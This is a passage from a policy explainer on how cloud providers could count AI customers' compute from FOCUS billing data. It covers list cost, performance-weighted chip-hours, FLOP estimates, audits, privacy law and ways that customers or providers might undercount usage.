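The list-cost total is right here only because the purchase and the credit cancel out. Without the credit, it would be $2.09 million, 60% too high, because the commitment and the use it covers both have a list cost. micflan (2024) warns about this double counting in *Learning FOCUS*, a guide on Microsoft's technical blog. Credits can also make the total too low. If Hazel had no commitment and paid its $1.05 million invoice entirely with credits, the total would be $262,000, a fifth of the true figure. The provider can avoid both errors by adding up only the usage rows.

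A provider might also record free use as a 100% discount, as under Microsoft's sponsorship terms. Hazel's usage row would then show zero for the contracted, effective and billed costs, but it would still include the list cost and the chip-hours.

### Prepayments and unused capacity

If Hazel had paid for the whole year in advance, its first invoice would have been $9.42 million before credits, and the next eleven would have been zero. Its effective cost would still have been $785,000 a month. In a smaller example from micflan, a one-year commitment appears as a single $365 charge in billed cost and as $1 a day in effective cost. Effective cost corrects for the timing of payments, but not for the customer's discounts.

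FOCUS also separates capacity a customer used from capacity it paid for but didn't use. If Hazel runs only 200 of its 256 chips, the file must include a separate row for the unused part of the commitment. That row covers 40,880 chip-hours at an effective cost of $172,000, and its consumed quantity is blank.

Those hours count as compute supplied only if the provider kept the chips ready for Hazel. FOCUS has separate fields for unused commitments and unused reservations, so a provider can include idle reservations and leave out commitments that reserved no machines. The provider has to exclude those commitments explicitly, because their unused portions are still categorized as usage and still have a list cost.

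The same method works for minimum payments. Elm's $400 million true-up would appear in its own row as the unused portion of a contract commitment, and the provider could filter that row out.

FOCUS lets a provider leave the quantity blank when it corrects an earlier month, so a refund for broken machines might reduce the cost without reducing the chip-hours. Nebius notes a "known industry limitation" in its consumed-quantity field and a deviation from the standard in its effective cost. A regulator would have to check how each provider fills in these fields before comparing customers across providers.

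### List cost as a replacement for spend

List cost would have ranked Aster and Birch correctly if they rented from the same provider, since Birch's would have been five times as high. Providers would have little extra work because every FOCUS row already includes the figure, and they wouldn't need to know anything about the chips.

List cost changes whenever the provider changes its prices, which weakens it as a measure of compute. The table below shows the cost of Hazel's 186,880 chip-hours at several H100 list prices from the earlier comparison.

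| Provider and date | List price per chip-hour | Hazel's list cost for the month |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, May 2025 | $12.29 | $2.30 million |
| AWS, April 2026 | $6.88 | $1.29 million |
| CoreWeave, earlier in 2026 | $6.16 | $1.15 million |
| CoreWeave, December 2026 | $8.07 | $1.51 million |
| Google, cheapest region | $11.06 | $2.07 million |
| Google, most expensive region | $15.83 | $2.96 million |

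The highest figure is 2.6 times the lowest for the same chips and hours. The spread is smaller than for actual bills, but it could still put a customer in the wrong tier. If a regulator had set a boundary in May 2025 at the list cost of 10 million chip-hours on AWS, the same dollar amount would have equaled 17.9 million chip-hours after the price cut in June. Providers also set their own list prices, so they could move customers across a boundary by changing a price that few large customers pay.

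A regulator could stop the drift by publishing fixed prices, as in the adapted version of SB 1047's method. But providers would then need to count chip-hours before applying those prices, so list cost would lose its main advantage.

Private contracts are a worse problem. The Joint Development Foundation requires a list-price field only from providers that publish prices before discounts. When a stand-alone charge has no list price, the foundation's rules set the list cost equal to the billed cost. The total then no longer corrects for that customer's discount, with no warning that the correction is missing. Custom clusters may have no published price, and the largest developers are the most likely to rent them. It's hard to see what the list price would have been for the supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI.

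### Performance-weighted chip-hours

The other replacement needs no prices. The provider multiplies the chip-hours on each type of chip by that chip's speed relative to an H100, then adds up the results:

weighted chip-hours = sum of (chip-hours × chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed)

Suppose Hazel replaces half its H100s with B200s, which are about 2.3 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. It still has 256 chips, so its plain chip-hours don't change.

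| Hazel's chips for the month | Plain chip-hours | Weighted chip-hours | List cost at CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 A100s | 187,000 | 59,000 | $0.79 million |
| 256 H100s | 187,000 | 187,000 | $1.51 million |
| 128 H100s and 128 B200s | 187,000 | 306,000 | $2.10 million |

The B200s raise Hazel's peak computing by 64%, but its list cost rises by only 39%. The A100s do less than a third of the H100s' work for about half the list cost. The weighted count is the only one of the three measures that reflects what the chips can do, and it is the same whether the customer has credits, a three-year plan or a secret contract.

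The provider needs a short table that lists each product's chip model, number of chips per machine and peak speed. Since only a few dozen products would matter, a regulator could maintain one table for all providers. It could use the total processing performance (TPP) scores in US export rules as weights. The results would still depend on the choice of number format, and the weights would ignore memory, but these errors would be the same at every provider and wouldn't change with market prices.

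A provider can also report weighted chip-hours without disclosing the customer's rate.

### From chip-hours to operations

Comparing a customer's compute with a threshold set in FLOP takes one more step, which Heim and colleagues call "compute accounting". They describe two ways to do it. The theoretical method multiplies the peak speed of the chips available to the customer by the time they were available and by an assumed utilisation. The empirical method uses measurements from the hardware.

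Avellar and Grunewald put nearly the same calculation at the centre of the audits they proposed in 2026:

FLOP = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

| Term | Source | Hazel's month |
|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | Chip table, using the product on the bill | 989 trillion |
| Number of chips | Billing record, plus the chips per machine | 256 |
| Active seconds | Billing record for time supplied, telemetry for time busy | 2.63 million |
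| Utilisation | Telemetry or an assumption | Unknown |

Without telemetry (readings from the machines themselves), the billing record gives only an upper limit on compute. Hazel's chips could have performed at most 6.7 × 10^23 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. An estimate of how many they did perform depends on the assumed utilisation. It roughly doubles, from 2.3 × 10^23 at the 34% that Heim and colleagues assume in one example to 4.8 × 10^23 at the 72% implied by Heim and Koessler's cost estimate.

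The utilization rate also has to match the hours it is multiplied by. If Hazel's chips are busy for 60% of the hours it pays for and reach 40% of peak speed while busy, they average 24% of peak speed over all the billed hours. A provider that multiplied all the billed hours by 40% would overstate Hazel's work by two-thirds.

If a provider assumes the same utilisation for every customer, ranking them by estimated FLOP gives the same order as ranking them by weighted chip-hours, so the choice matters little for sorting customers. A FLOP figure is more useful when the regulator wants to know whether a customer could have trained a model above a legal threshold.

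Providers can get better estimates from counters on the chips, traffic to and from the chips' memory, or power draw. Measuring power is the least intrusive option, but power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so the provider has to calibrate it for each machine. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in 2023 and 2024 and found that they often already collect this kind of data to improve their services. Customers could disguise some of the readings by changing how their software runs, though this would probably slow it down.

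The pattern over time matters as well as the total. Hazel's 187,000 chip-hours could also come from about 7,800 H100s running for a single day. A customer might train part of a model at that rate, then continue at another provider, staying below the threshold at each. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to track the rate of computing as well as the amount. Hourly rows with an identifier for each machine, which FOCUS allows, are enough to rebuild the rate, but a monthly total is not.

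Telemetry can also suggest what the chips were doing. In one test that Heim and colleagues cite, software using chip readings identified AI workloads across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. They caution that the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. A provider applying only a size threshold doesn't need to identify the workload.

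### The proposed audits

Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, a cloud provider would gather its allocation logs and billing records for each customer, calculate the FLOP and compare the total with the chip-hours it had billed. If it couldn't measure utilisation, it would use a default figure. Twice a year it would send the results, with supporting records, to the US export-control office or an accredited auditor.

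Comparing jobs with billed hours should reveal work missing from one set of records, unless the provider has falsified both. Avellar and Grunewald accept that most of their methods rely to some extent on records that the company could forge. They rate the audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and suggest limiting them to large customers in high-risk countries.

Reports every six months would also come too late to stop a 90-day training run. They are better suited to checking the provider's own running totals, like those Egan and Heim proposed, than to replacing them.

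### Privacy and the legal status of usage data

Heim and Egan (2023) argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the export-control office, that controls based on compute use would not require sacrificing privacy, because providers already collect the data for billing. Lu's (2025) legal analysis in *Compute Monitoring*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, supports much of that argument for the United States.

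The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but in 1979 the Supreme Court held that it did not protect the phone numbers a person dialled, which the phone company recorded for its own business purposes. Lu reasons from this that records of compute purchased, usage logs and details of the machines supplied would probably not be protected either. Lu expects code and training data to remain protected, especially when the customer has encrypted them.

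The First Amendment limits what the government can force a company to say. Courts have allowed requirements to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if the burden is not excessive. In Lu's view, a requirement to report when a training run took place and how much computing it used would probably qualify. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks would be easier to challenge, because the provider would be giving an opinion. A duty to write software that breaks the customer's encryption would also be easier to challenge.

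Weighted chip-hours are on the safer side of both lines. Telemetry is harder to place. Lu treats usage logs as unprotected, but warns that a rule could become too burdensome if providers had to build new tools to examine customers' training. Heim and colleagues add that some readings from individual machines could expose details of the customer's data. A regulator that needs only a size tier can avoid these problems by leaving out utilisation.

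Usage totals can still be commercially sensitive, because a rival could infer from a sudden rise in a developer's chip-hours that a large training run had begun. This makes it awkward for providers to pool their counts, which they would need to do to catch customers who split their orders between providers. Heim and Egan suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets companies find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Each provider would learn only that a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of computing elsewhere.

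### Bills without chip-hours

Some customers don't rent chips but use a model through the cloud, and they may pay by the token (a short piece of text) or by the job. FOCUS can record those units, but converting tokens to chip-hours requires knowing which model ran and how efficiently, which a chip table doesn't show. Heim and colleagues leave services that offer ready-made models out of their scheme. That seems reasonable for customers who only ask a model questions, since they can't use the chips to train their own. Managed training is a bigger gap, because a customer could pay for each job while the provider chose the chips. The provider would have to take the chip-hours from its internal logs.

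When a customer buys through a reseller, its billing file may not show whose chips it is using. FOCUS has separate fields for the company that sells a service, the company that hosts it and the company that sends the invoice, but a reseller that doesn't disclose its host can enter its own name as the host. The host's file may show only the reseller, not the customer.

Combining the two files can also count the same computing twice. To prevent double counting, FOCUS sets billed cost to zero for companies that don't handle the invoicing, and effective cost to zero for companies where the charge did not originate. It has no such rule for list cost or consumed quantity, so if a host and a reseller both reported Hazel's 187,000 chip-hours, a regulator who added them up would get 374,000.

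The investment fund Cedar rented 5,000 H100s for its startups. If it opened a separate sub-account for each startup, the provider could use the sub-account field in FOCUS to see how many chip-hours each one had. Cedar would still have to tell the provider which startup each sub-account belonged to.

Leases of entire data centres may not mention chips. A developer that installs its own hardware might pay for the building by the megawatt. If it leases 100 megawatts and each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site can run about 71,000 H100s. If the developer instead installs B200s that need 2 kilowatts each, the site can run only 50,000, but they provide about 59% more peak computing. The landlord's bill would be the same for both. A regulator would need the chip supplier's invoices or an inventory of the site to measure the computing.

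### When the provider has invested in its customer

A provider that owns part of its customer may prefer a low count of the customer's chip-hours, and credits make it easier to produce one. FOCUS requires the billed costs in a file to match the invoice, apart from small rounding differences, so deleting a row with a charge would create a mismatch. But Hazel's usage row has a billed cost of zero because the commitment covered it. If the provider deleted that row, the file would still match the invoice but would omit all 187,000 chip-hours.

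Auditors could look for missing hours by comparing the billing records with the hardware's total capacity. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.3 million chip-hours available in a 730-hour month. If the records assign 5 million to customers and 300,000 to repairs and idle time, the provider has to explain the other 2 million. If it says the chips were idle for those hours too, electricity readings would help test the claim, because Heim and colleagues note that a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one.

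The provider might also have used the missing 2 million chip-hours itself. Heim and colleagues want their rules to cover companies that supply computing to themselves, so that an AI developer can't avoid a check by labelling its use as internal. Such use may never produce an invoice, but the provider can still meter it. FOCUS allows billing data to come from internal platforms. A regulator could require the same chip-hour count for a provider's own AI division as for its outside customers.

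The customer's copy of the billing file is another check, since FOCUS exists mainly to give customers usable data. This check is weaker here because a developer and its investor may both want to avoid scrutiny.

Even a count of the hardware can be wrong. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling servers to China. The alleged scheme involved setting out non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to look for signs of tampering and check that the machines run.
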